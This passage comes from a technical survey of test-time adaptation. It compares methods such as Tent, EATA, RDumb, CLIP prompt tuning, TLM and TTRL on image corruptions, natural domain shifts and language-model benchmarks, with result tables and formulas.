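EATA, which skips uncertain predictions and keeps the parameters close to their original values, cut the error rate from 82% to 52% with ResNet-50 and from 68% to 35% with the transformer. Tuning can explain little of this improvement, because Yu and colleagues chose each method's settings with labels for only one corruption, Gaussian noise, and then used those settings on all 15.

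The averages hide some failures. On frosted images, Tent lowered the transformer's accuracy from 26.6% to 20.0%. When Tent made ten passes over the same images, accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The average over all corruptions still rose to 53.2% because accuracy kept improving on most of the others.

### The same methods on other shifts

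Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on Office-Home and DomainNet-126, which include photographs, paintings and drawings as separate domains. The next table compares the accuracy of convolutional networks on these datasets with their accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Office-Home | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 31.7 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
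| CoTTA | 38.9 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| EATA | 48.3 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| T3A | 18.1 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| NRC, whole target in advance | 32.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 |
| AdaContrast, whole target in advance | 27.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 |

EATA gained 30 points on ImageNet-C but only 0.9 on Office-Home and 4.2 on DomainNet-126. It also removed a larger share of the errors on ImageNet-C (37%) than on Office-Home (2%) or DomainNet-126 (10%), so the difference is not just due to ImageNet-C having more errors to correct.

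The ranking of methods also changed. T3A, which adjusts only the classifier to the test images and leaves the features unchanged, did not improve accuracy on corrupted photographs but was the best online method on the other two datasets. NRC and AdaContrast did better still. They received all target images in advance and could train on them repeatedly, so the comparison with online methods is uneven. However, more passes alone don't explain their lead, since EATA reached only 61.2% on Office-Home after ten passes.

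### Why corruptions are an easy case

Many corruptions change the values in a network's channels in roughly the same way for every image. Suppose fog turns each value x in a channel into ax + b, with a greater than 0. The channel's mean μ becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so normalization with the new statistics gives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

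The fog cancels exactly, whatever a and b are. Real corruptions affect the deeper layers in more complicated ways, but a partial correction can still make enough predictions right for entropy minimization to improve the model further. ImageNet-C also contains the same photographs as the clean test set, so the objects, viewpoints and class proportions don't change. When the images are shuffled, a batch mean therefore mainly reflects the corruption.

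Shifting and scaling a channel's values may not correct for a change of viewpoint. Suppose a channel responds to handles and has the value 7 for mugs and 3 for bowls. If the target images show mugs from above, the channel may have the value 3 for both objects. No shift or scale can then separate them, so the network would have to use other features. When the class proportions change, recomputing the statistics can even remove useful information, as with the batch of only tumor patches.

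Yu and colleagues explain their results similarly. They suggest that the means and variances in the normalization layers differ little between the domains of Office-Home and DomainNet-126, so recomputing these statistics corrects little.

### Adaptation against recomputed statistics

Recomputing batch statistics takes little compute, so more elaborate methods should have to beat it. Gui, Li and Ji (2024) made this comparison in *Active Test-Time Adaptation* on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and on VLCS, which combines four collections of ordinary photographs. They trained on one domain and then presented the other three in sequence. The table gives the percent accuracy averaged over those three.

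| Method | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 62.5 | 40.9 |
| Tent, one step per batch | 58.9 | 42.3 |
| Tent, ten steps per batch | 48.5 | 36.4 |
| EATA | 60.7 | 41.0 |
| CoTTA | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| SAR, one step per batch | 60.1 | 41.0 |

On PACS, recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 19 points, and every method that also trained the model lost some of that gain. Changes to the model carried over from one domain to the next, so part of the loss came from accumulated errors. But even on art, the first domain in the sequence, the best method (SAR with ten steps) was only 1.3 points better than recomputing the statistics alone.

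VLCS is closer to a natural shift because the medium stays the same. Most methods scored within about a point of the unadapted model there, but Tent with ten steps per batch lost almost five points. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on two collections and lowered it by 8 on the third.

Gui and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation needs some labels. Their method uses labels for selected images that the model is uncertain about. It also trains on the original model's confident predictions, so that the adapted model stays accurate on the source data. With fewer than 300 labels, its accuracy on PACS averaged 74.4%, 12 points higher than with recomputed normalization statistics alone.

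### The case for self-learning

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, make the strongest case that gains extend beyond corruptions. They use "self-learning" to mean entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling, and report consistent improvements across network types and sizes, pretraining methods and shifts. Their best models reached error rates of 17.4% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and 14.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them.

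Their setting is easier than a changing stream. The shift is fixed, and the model can make several passes over the target images. As in Tent, they usually update only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. Their main addition is a loss that tolerates wrong pseudo-labels. If p is the probability that the model gives to the pseudo-label, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1$$

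As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual classification loss, which pushes the pseudo-label's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The new loss multiplies that push by p<sup>q</sup>. With q = 0.8, the push falls from 0.90 to 0.14 for a pseudo-label with 10% probability, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for one with 90%. Doubtful labels therefore have much less influence, while confident ones, whether right or wrong, keep nearly all of theirs.

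The low error rates alone do not measure how much adaptation helped, because the baseline network misclassifies only 11.6% of clean ImageNet images and would probably have handled unusual images fairly well without adapting. Rusak and colleagues introduced another dataset, ImageNet-D, because it remained difficult even with adaptation. Their evidence supports adapting to a large, fixed collection of target images, but it does not cover streams in which the shift or the order of classes changes.

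### Ordered streams

Benchmarks usually shuffle the test images, so they don't show that test-time adaptation can collapse when, for example, a wildlife camera photographs only deer for an hour.

LAME, a method from 2022, corrects a model's predictions without changing the model itself. It adjusts the class probabilities within a batch so that images with similar features get similar labels, while staying close to the model's original output. In a batch of deer, for example, a blurred deer that the model misclassifies as a cow can be relabeled as a deer. Because no parameters change, errors can't carry over to later batches.

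LAME helps only if neighbors usually share a class. In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 100 equally common classes, an image shares its class with an average of 0.63 others, so its nearest neighbor often belongs to a different class. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, LAME lowered accuracy on the shuffled images of CIFAR-100-C from 53.6% to 32.6%. On ImageNet-C, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so the number of same-class images in a batch can't be the whole explanation.

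NOTE, another method from 2022, keeps a small memory of past images, balanced by predicted class, and adapts on the memory instead of the latest batch. After an hour of deer images, the memory can still contain earlier images of foxes and boars. But the balancing relies on the model's predictions, so it fails when the model confuses the species. NOTE also corrects an image's normalization only where the image's statistics clearly differ from the source statistics.

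*UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests such cases systematically with a benchmark of 36 kinds of stream. Domains and classes can each be balanced or imbalanced, and can each arrive at random, in related runs, or one after another. A table of transition probabilities determines what comes next. For example, if the next image has a 99% chance of showing the same class, runs of one class last 100 images on average. A method's result on one kind of stream is a poor guide to its results on the others, as LAME's losses on shuffled images illustrate.

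### Long runs and resetting

Short tests can miss a slow decline in accuracy. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) therefore created streams of 7.5 million corrupted images, ten times as long as the usual sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions. Each image has two corruptions, and from one image to the next, one gradually fades while the other grows stronger, as when fog turns to rain. The mixture keeps the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 near a fixed level (34%, 17% or 2%), so a fall in accuracy comes from the method, not from harder images.

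Their own method, RDumb, is deliberately simple. It uses EATA's image selection without the anchoring penalty and restores the original model every 1,000 batches. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Usual sequence | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
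| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Rusak and colleagues' robust pseudo-labels | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without anchoring | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA, and EATA without anchoring, appeared to work on the usual sequence but fell below the unadapted model on most of the long streams. CoTTA did so even though it restores a small random share of its parameters at every step. With anchoring, EATA stayed above the unadapted model when used with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer its accuracy on the medium stream was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

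Resetting works because adaptation is fast and the later decline is slow. On separate test corruptions, EATA without anchoring reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches. Resetting every 1,000 batches therefore requires a short period of relearning but prevents the long decline. Resetting doesn't always help, though. On the hard stream, RDumb lowered the accuracy of a Swin transformer from 9.3% to 8.0%.

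*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects to periodic resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and the best interval probably differs between applications. It reports comparable accuracy with a method that needs no reset interval. It also finds long-run problems on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, so these problems are not limited to corrupted images. The drops matter if every prediction counts, as in a hospital. The choice of interval seems less critical, at least on corrupted images. When Press and colleagues tried intervals between 500 and 2,000 batches, accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7%.

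Entropy minimization makes the network's weights grow steadily, but Press and colleagues found that the weights exploded only after accuracy had collapsed. A developer therefore can't rely on exploding weights as an early warning to reset the model.

### Small batches and limited time

A single image provides little information about the shift. According to Yu and colleagues, mixing source and target statistics, as Schneider and colleagues proposed, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.2% to 33.7% with batches of 64 images, but only to 24.1% with single images. MEMO, which adapts to altered copies of one image, reached 24.8%. But it scored 1.0 points below the unadapted model on Office-Home and 1.4 points below it on DomainNet-126.

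Adaptation also takes time. Ordinary prediction runs the network forward once. Tent also runs backward through it to compute the update, and CoTTA additionally processes several altered copies of each image. Most benchmarks supply the next batch only after the method has finished the current one. If images instead arrive at a constant rate, a method that takes three times the interval between batches can process only one batch in three.

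*Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* accounted for adaptation time by supplying data at a constant speed. Under this condition, SHOT (2020) beat the newer but slower SAR. *BoTTA* (2025) examines adaptation on devices with limited resources, and criticizes earlier benchmarks for neglecting mixed corruptions and streams with only a few classes. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine methods under time limits. It compares adaptation time with the roughly 39 milliseconds its ResNet-50 needs to classify a batch of 64 images on a desktop graphics card. Three of the nine methods need no backward pass, which gives them an advantage when deadlines are tight.

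### Choosing settings

Test-time methods are sensitive to their learning rate, number of steps and confidence threshold. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy threshold far enough, EATA collapsed to almost chance accuracy, but RDumb did not collapse at the same threshold.

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to study such problems under the same conditions. They found that good settings are very hard to choose because each update changes the model that receives the next batch, so a setting that looks good on early batches may cause a collapse later. Results also depended strongly on the quality of the source model, and no method could handle all common kinds of shift, even with its best settings.

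Rusak and colleagues propose a partial solution: tuning on corruptions that do not occur in the final test. A developer can produce these from labeled source images, without any target labels. This is harder for natural shifts, because adding noise to a photograph is easier than simulating a new country or hospital. They also point out that poor tuning can make older methods look worse than they are. For example, AdaContrast beat Tent in the original AdaContrast paper, but that comparison used Tent's default settings on a new dataset.

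Ericsson and colleagues found this difference between corruptions and other shifts in their own tests, where they reset the model after each batch. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, Tent improved accuracy even when they chose its settings with label-free scores. On Office-Home, even the best settings, chosen with target labels, gained only 2 to 3 points. Label-free scores did worse because they sometimes selected harmful settings over the unadapted model.

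### Detecting harmful adaptation

If settings can't be made safe in advance, a developer can still try to detect when the model is failing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm that needs no target labels. It flags uncertain predictions and uses their frequency to estimate a lower limit for the error rate.

Every wrong prediction is either flagged or missed, so

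$$\text{error rate} = \text{flagged} - \text{flagged but correct} + \text{missed errors}$$

Only the first term on the right can be measured in the target. Schirmer and colleagues measure the second on labeled source data and assume that it grows in the target by no more than the share of missed errors. Under this assumption, the target error rate is at least the flagged share in the target minus the share of source images that were flagged but correct. Suppose the model flags 30% of target images, and 4% of source images were flagged but correct. The target error rate is then at least 26%. If the source error rate was 8% and the developer tolerates an increase of 5 points, the limit is 13%, so the alarm should sound.

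The actual procedure also allows for sampling error, and it remains valid however often the developer checks. In the experiments, it limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%, provided the assumption held. Because Tent makes a model more confident whether or not it is right, the procedure recalculates the threshold for "uncertain" after each update, using 1,000 labeled source examples, which a hospital that received only the model would not have.

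Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. It sounded within 25 batches under severe noise on ImageNet-C and stayed silent on clean images. In land-use classification of satellite images from later years, as in WILDS, the error rate rose gradually but stayed within the tolerated limit, and the alarm correctly stayed silent. When they set the learning rate too high to make Tent collapse to predicting a single class, the alarm sounded soon afterward.

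An alarm compares the adapted model's error with the source error, not with the error the unadapted model would have made on the same images, so it does not show that adaptation caused the problem. Under severe noise, EATA can make far fewer errors than the unadapted model and still exceed the limit. For the same reason, the absence of an alarm on the satellite images does not show that adapting helped there.

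The alarm can also miss confident mistakes. On the dense and sparse patches, a model that relies on cell density would be equally confident whether density or stain determined the label, so the same share of its predictions would be flagged in both cases. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires labeled target data. They also warn that the alarm may come too late where delayed detection is harmful. For T3A and a similar method, which adjust only the classifier, uncertainty was such a poor signal that the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance between an image's features and the nearest class prototype worked better.

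## Test-time adaptation of vision-language and language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short description of each class, so a test-time method can adjust the descriptions or the comparison without changing the image encoder. The baseline here is the unadapted model.

Suppose a satellite photograph of a river has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with "a photo of a river" and 0.25 with "a photo of a highway". CLIP usually divides these values by 0.01 before computing probabilities, so the small difference gives "highway" a probability of 73%. A slight change to a description or a score could correct the mistake.

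### Adjusting descriptions and remembering images

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT, 2022) replaces the fixed words "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors. As Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, describe it, TPT treats each image separately:

1. Make 63 strongly altered copies of the image and one slightly altered copy.
2. Classify all 64 with CLIP and keep the copies whose predictions have the lowest entropy.
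3. Change the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of the average prediction for those copies.
4. Classify the slightly altered copy with the new prompt.

TPT uses the same loss as MEMO, but first discards the augmented copies on which the model is uncertain and updates only the prompt. Like MEMO, it can make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

TDA (2024) trains nothing. It stores the features of earlier test images with their pseudo-labels, and for each class it keeps the images with the lowest entropy. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, give a general formula for such caches. With one average stored feature m<sub>c</sub> per class, the score of class c is

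$$s_c = \cos(f, t_c) + \alpha\, e^{-\beta\,(1-\cos(f,\,m_c))}$$

Here f is the new image's feature vector and t<sub>c</sub> is the vector for the description. The weight α sets the influence of the cache, and β sets how quickly that influence falls as images become less similar. Suppose α is 0.05, β is 5, and the river photograph has a similarity of 0.9 with the stored rivers and 0.7 with the stored highways. The scores become 0.270 for river and 0.261 for highway, so CLIP now gives "river" a probability of 71%. TDA also keeps a second cache of uncertain images, which it uses as evidence against some classes.

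The correction depends on the stored pseudo-labels, and Liang and colleagues found that these became less accurate as testing went on, because CLIP can be confident and wrong. Their method favors images that CLIP assigns to the same class across several differently worded descriptions.

### Fifteen methods under one protocol

Sheng and colleagues built a benchmark, TTA-VLM, that tests 15 methods on 15 datasets with the same starting models and class descriptions, and with each method's published settings. Ten datasets are fine-grained tasks such as recognizing pets, cars, textures or land use. The other five are ImageNet and four shifted versions of it: newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs that standard models misclassify.

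The table gives results, in percent, for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after grouping predictions by confidence. ZERO takes a vote among the model's confident predictions on altered copies of the test image, BoostAdapter adds altered copies to a cache, and ECALP spreads labels between similar test images.

| Method | Accuracy, fine-grained | Accuracy, shifted ImageNet | Calibration error, fine-grained |
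|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 55.84 | 40.70 | 5.70 |
| TPT | 57.80 | 43.83 | 11.30 |
| ZERO | 55.76 | 44.24 | n/a |
| TDA | 58.10 | 42.24 | 9.21 |
| BoostAdapter | 58.60 | 44.86 | 17.25 |
| ECALP | 59.38 | 42.45 | 32.21 |

The "illusion of progress" in the paper's title refers mainly to progress since TPT. The best later methods beat TPT by only 1.6 points on the fine-grained tasks and 1.0 on the shifted sets. Compared with unadapted CLIP, however, the best methods gained 3.5 and 4.2 points respectively, and 13 of the 14 methods tested with this encoder improved the fine-grained average. These gains are still modest, since the best method removed only about 8% of the errors on the fine-grained tasks.

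Some averages depend heavily on one dataset. A version of DMN that uses only slight alterations gained an average of 2.2 points across the fine-grained tasks, but about two thirds of that came from satellite images, where accuracy rose from 23.7% to 37.8%.

TPT's gain on the fine-grained tasks shrank as the starting model improved, from 2.0 points with the ResNet-50 to 1.1 with a vision transformer version of CLIP and 0.2 with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. The six other methods tried with SigLIP all lowered its accuracy from the initial 73.89%. On the shifted ImageNet sets, however, six of the seven methods improved SigLIP, and ZERO raised its average from 67.34% to 72.44%. More than four fifths of ZERO's gain came from the photographs that standard models misclassify, where accuracy rose by 16.8 points, while accuracy on sketches fell by 0.1 points.

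Some test-time methods help less, or reduce accuracy, when CLIP has already been fine-tuned on labeled data. TPT's gain on the fine-grained tasks fell to 0.9 points when it was combined with CoOp, which learns the prompt from 16 labeled ImageNet images per class. With TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images, TPT and most other single-image methods reduced accuracy, but ECALP raised it by 5.0 points.

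### Confidence, memory and cost

Calibration error rose with every method for which Sheng and colleagues measured it. ECALP had the highest fine-grained accuracy but by far the worst calibration. If it was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 92% while its accuracy was 59%. Poor calibration matters if, for example, a hospital sends only uncertain cases to a specialist. C-TPT, which adds a penalty based on how spread out the class descriptions' features are, limited calibration error to 6.61% but was 0.4 points less accurate than TPT.

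Another weakness of caches is that one user's images can affect another's results. Mixing adversarial images into the stream lowered TDA's accuracy on the remaining clean satellite images from 33.3% to 23.1%, the same accuracy as without adaptation.

The methods also differ in computing time. The unadapted vision transformer took 71 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images, while TDA took 74 and TPT took 442. Rewriting the descriptions can take even less computation, since it needs no target images. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which replacing scientific species names with common English ones improved classification. Adaptation should therefore also have to outperform an unadapted model with well-chosen descriptions.

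### Language models that train on test questions

Several techniques make a language model more accurate during use, but only some of them learn from unlabeled target data.

| Technique | Do the model's weights change? | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, or a vote among several answers | No | More computation per question |
| Retrieval | No | Documents added to the prompt |
| Training on solved examples | Yes | Labeled demonstrations |
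| Label-free test-time training | Yes | The test questions alone |

Label-free training can start from the wording of the questions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to predict the text of test questions. Their method, TLM, lowers the perplexity of each question:

$$P(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

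Here x<sub>t</sub> is the t-th of T tokens, which are words or parts of words. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Training on questions about crop diseases teaches a model their vocabulary and phrasing, but not the answers.

TLM helps only if the updates that make a question more predictable to the model also make its correct answer more predictable. A developer can't check this without the correct answers, and the same is true of the similar condition for training on image rotations. Hu and colleagues found that TLM's condition held in 98.75% of batches from their own specialist datasets.

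TLM skips questions with a perplexity below about 20 and gives the most weight to the least predictable ones. EATA does the opposite and learns from confident predictions. The difference makes sense because EATA's pseudo-labels may be wrong, whereas the words of a question are real data even when the model predicts them poorly.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B. The geography and medicine scores measure how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, while the arithmetic and logic scores give the share of answers that are exactly correct.

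| Task | Unadapted | Tent | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.807 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.455 | 0.438 | 0.487 |

Tent made the specialist answers much worse. Hu and colleagues suggest this happened because its entropy minimization does not account for how each generated word depends on the words before it.

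TLM's gains on the specialist tasks are harder to interpret than its exact-match results, because an answer can resemble the reference more closely in style without being more accurate. The paper claims a relative improvement of at least 20% on the specialist tasks, but Llama2-13B improved by only 16% on finance. On exact match, TLM improved all 12 scores across four models and three reasoning tasks, by up to 13.4 points, but half of the gains were 1.3 points or less.

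The main experiments adapted the models offline. When Llama3-8B instead answered questions as they arrived and updated after every 100, its gain in medicine fell from 0.111 to 0.008. Its gains in geography and finance were also smaller, but its gain in agriculture was larger.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains on the model's answers instead of the question text. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply it to questions with a short final answer:

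1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely.
5. When the question comes up again, the updated model votes on a new pseudo-label.

The method trains the model on the whole test set, for 10 to 80 passes depending on the set's size, and then tests it on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

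| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

These gains are far larger than most others from unlabeled natural data. On all the benchmarks, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on average than a vote among 64 answers from the original model. Training therefore did more than teach the models to reproduce their original votes. On MATH-500, TTRL also came close to reinforcement learning with the true test answers. Training on one benchmark improved results on the others, so the model had not simply memorized answers to the test questions.

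However, the starting models explain much of the gain. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran TTRL on models already trained to follow instructions, whereas several of the largest original gains came from base models without this training. The two studies can be compared on MATH-500.

| Model | Base version, before and after TTRL | Instruction-tuned version, before and after TTRL |
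|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 → 73.0 | 73.2 → 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 → 80.5 | 74.0 → 79.5 |

TTRL raised the score of the smaller model's base version by 40 points, but only to the level that the instruction-tuned version reached without TTRL. It raised the instruction-tuned version's score by about 5 points. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different training and sampling settings, but it suggests that much of the reported gain came from abilities that ordinary instruction tuning also brings out, such as finishing a solution in the expected form. Before TTRL, the small base model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, which also suggests that something other than mathematical ability limited its score.

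### When the majority is wrong

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first pseudo-labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". If the correct answer is 7 but the pseudo-label, set by majority vote, is 5, a solution that ends in 12 still correctly gets a reward of 0.

The 92% overstates how good the signal is. Suppose 12 of 100 solutions give the same wrong answer, 4 give the correct one, and the other 84 give scattered wrong answers. The rewards are right for those 84, but the 12 solutions that share a wrong answer get all the positive rewards and the 4 correct ones get none. Training on such a question reinforces the wrong answer, so any benefit has to come from questions where the most common answer is right.

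More samples don't help when the model prefers the wrong answer. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among 15 samples is wrong about 21% of the time, and a vote among 65 is wrong only about 5% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same votes are wrong about 79% and 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for questions with two possible answers. Sampling error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but the share of questions on which the model prefers the wrong answer stays the same, and nobody can identify those questions without outside information.

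Repeated training then strengthens whichever answer is ahead. Suppose 40% of solutions give a wrong answer, 35% give the correct one, and each round doubles the odds of the leading answer. After three rounds, 84% of solutions give the wrong answer and 9% give the correct one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and checks the answers with external tools, which adds evidence beyond the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions, which helps when votes are split but doesn't catch wrong answers that most solutions agree on.

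Wang and colleagues' replication tested TTRL with five models on six benchmarks. TTRL improved 23 of the 30 results and lowered four, and training collapsed in the other three. The 7-billion-parameter model and the one specialized in mathematics improved on every benchmark. In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Five of the seven failures were on multiple-choice tests, perhaps because wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only a few options.

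The replication reports accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget, since a developer without labels can't tell when a model starts to decline. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes early success followed by collapse, but it treats small datasets as protection against collapse and test-time training as a safe application. The replication is evidence against relying on that protection, because two of its three collapses occurred on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

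Wang and colleagues also cite earlier reports that models can improve even with spurious rewards and may have memorized benchmark problems during pretraining. Either effect could make the votes look more informative than they are. A control run with random rewards and a test on newly written problems would help separate these explanations.

The paper's method makes smaller updates when the vote is split and tries to preserve answers that were once unanimous. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of the 30 cases, and it scored 45.3% where TTRL had cut the score to 10.9%. But it still collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same two models as TTRL did.

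## Continued pretraining and adversarial adaptation for text

Hu and colleagues' TLM trains a model on the wording of test questions. Continued pretraining is an older counterpart that takes place before deployment. The developer takes a language model already trained on general text, trains it further to predict words in unlabeled text from the target, and then fine-tunes it on labeled examples.

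BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, learn by masked language modeling, which hides about 15% of the words in a passage and minimizes

$$L_{\text{words}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M}\log p(x_t \mid \text{visible words})$$

where M is the set of hidden positions and x<sub>t</sub> is the word at position t. Models that generate text instead predict each word from the words before it.

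The labels for fine-tuning can come from the source or the target domain. An experiment tests unsupervised domain adaptation only if it fine-tunes on source labels alone. An experiment with target labels measures how much unlabeled text helps a developer who already has labels for the task in the target domain.

### Domain text and task text

The best-known study of continued pretraining, *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), uses target labels. It started from RoBERTa, which was pretrained on 160 gigabytes of general English text, and compared further pretraining on two kinds of text. Domain text is a large collection from the task's field, such as 2.7 million biomedical papers. Task text is only the task's own training examples without their labels, a far smaller collection that made training nearly 60 times faster.

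The table gives F1 scores on eight classification tasks, two in each of four domains. The last column is a control in which the model trained on text from an unrelated domain, for example product reviews before a biomedical task.

| Task | Target labels | No further pretraining | Domain text | Task text | Both | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations (biomedical) | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
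| Role of a sentence in an abstract (biomedical) | 18,040 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Purpose of a citation (computer science) | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Relations between terms (computer science) | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Partisan articles (news) | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| Topic of an article (news) | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
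| Helpfulness of a review (reviews) | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Sentiment of a film review (reviews) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Domain text raised the score by 2.8 points on average, but by only 1.4 points when the citation task, which has just 139 test examples, is excluded. The gains on partisan articles and review helpfulness are within the variation between runs.

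In the control, pretraining on unrelated text lowered the score on five tasks and raised it on two, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Even text from the same field may not help. When Gururangan and colleagues pretrained on the text of one biomedical task and fine-tuned on the other, the results were slightly worse than with no further pretraining.

Pretraining on unlabeled text from the task's own collection can help more than pretraining on a much larger collection from the whole domain. On the task of classifying sentences in abstracts, RoBERTa scored 79.3 with only 500 labels. Pretraining on 25 million biomedical documents raised this to 82.5, and pretraining on 180,000 unlabeled examples from the task's own collection raised it to 83.4. A developer who can choose what to collect should therefore start with text like the inputs the model will receive.

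### Shakespeare's English and tweets

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, Han and Eisenstein (2019) trained BERT to label each word's part of speech in English from the 15th to 17th centuries, using labels only from 20th-century English. The older text has spellings such as "vnto" and forms such as "hath". They first trained BERT to predict hidden words in a mixture of old and modern text, then fine-tuned it on the modern labels.

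The next table gives accuracy on the old texts, in percent. A word counts as familiar if it occurs in the labeled modern text.

| Training | All words | Familiar words | Unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only BERT | 85.3 | 90.4 | 71.1 |
| Continued pretraining, then source labels | 89.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Target labels | 98.8 | n/a | n/a |

Continued pretraining produced a relative gain of 33%. The two source-trained results imply that about a quarter of the words were unfamiliar, and these words account for more than 90% of the gain. Most of them also appear in the unlabeled old text, where BERT could learn how writers used them.

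Much of the remaining error comes from familiar words. In the modern labels, "to" always has the same special tag, but the labels for the old texts distinguish "to study" from "to Italy". The adapted model made 5,337 errors on this word. Unlabeled text doesn't show that two groups of annotators followed different rules, so adapting to it couldn't close the whole gap to the model trained with target labels.

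Their second task was to find names in tweets after training on labeled news. Continued pretraining on the available tweets and a million more raised F1 from 57.7 to 60.0. Including the test tweets in the unlabeled text raised F1 to 62.8, compared with 64.3 for training with target labels. The test tweets were about shootings and cybersecurity, so pretraining on them probably exposed BERT to the names it then had to find. That helps a researcher with a fixed collection to analyze, but doesn't show how well the model would do on next month's tweets.

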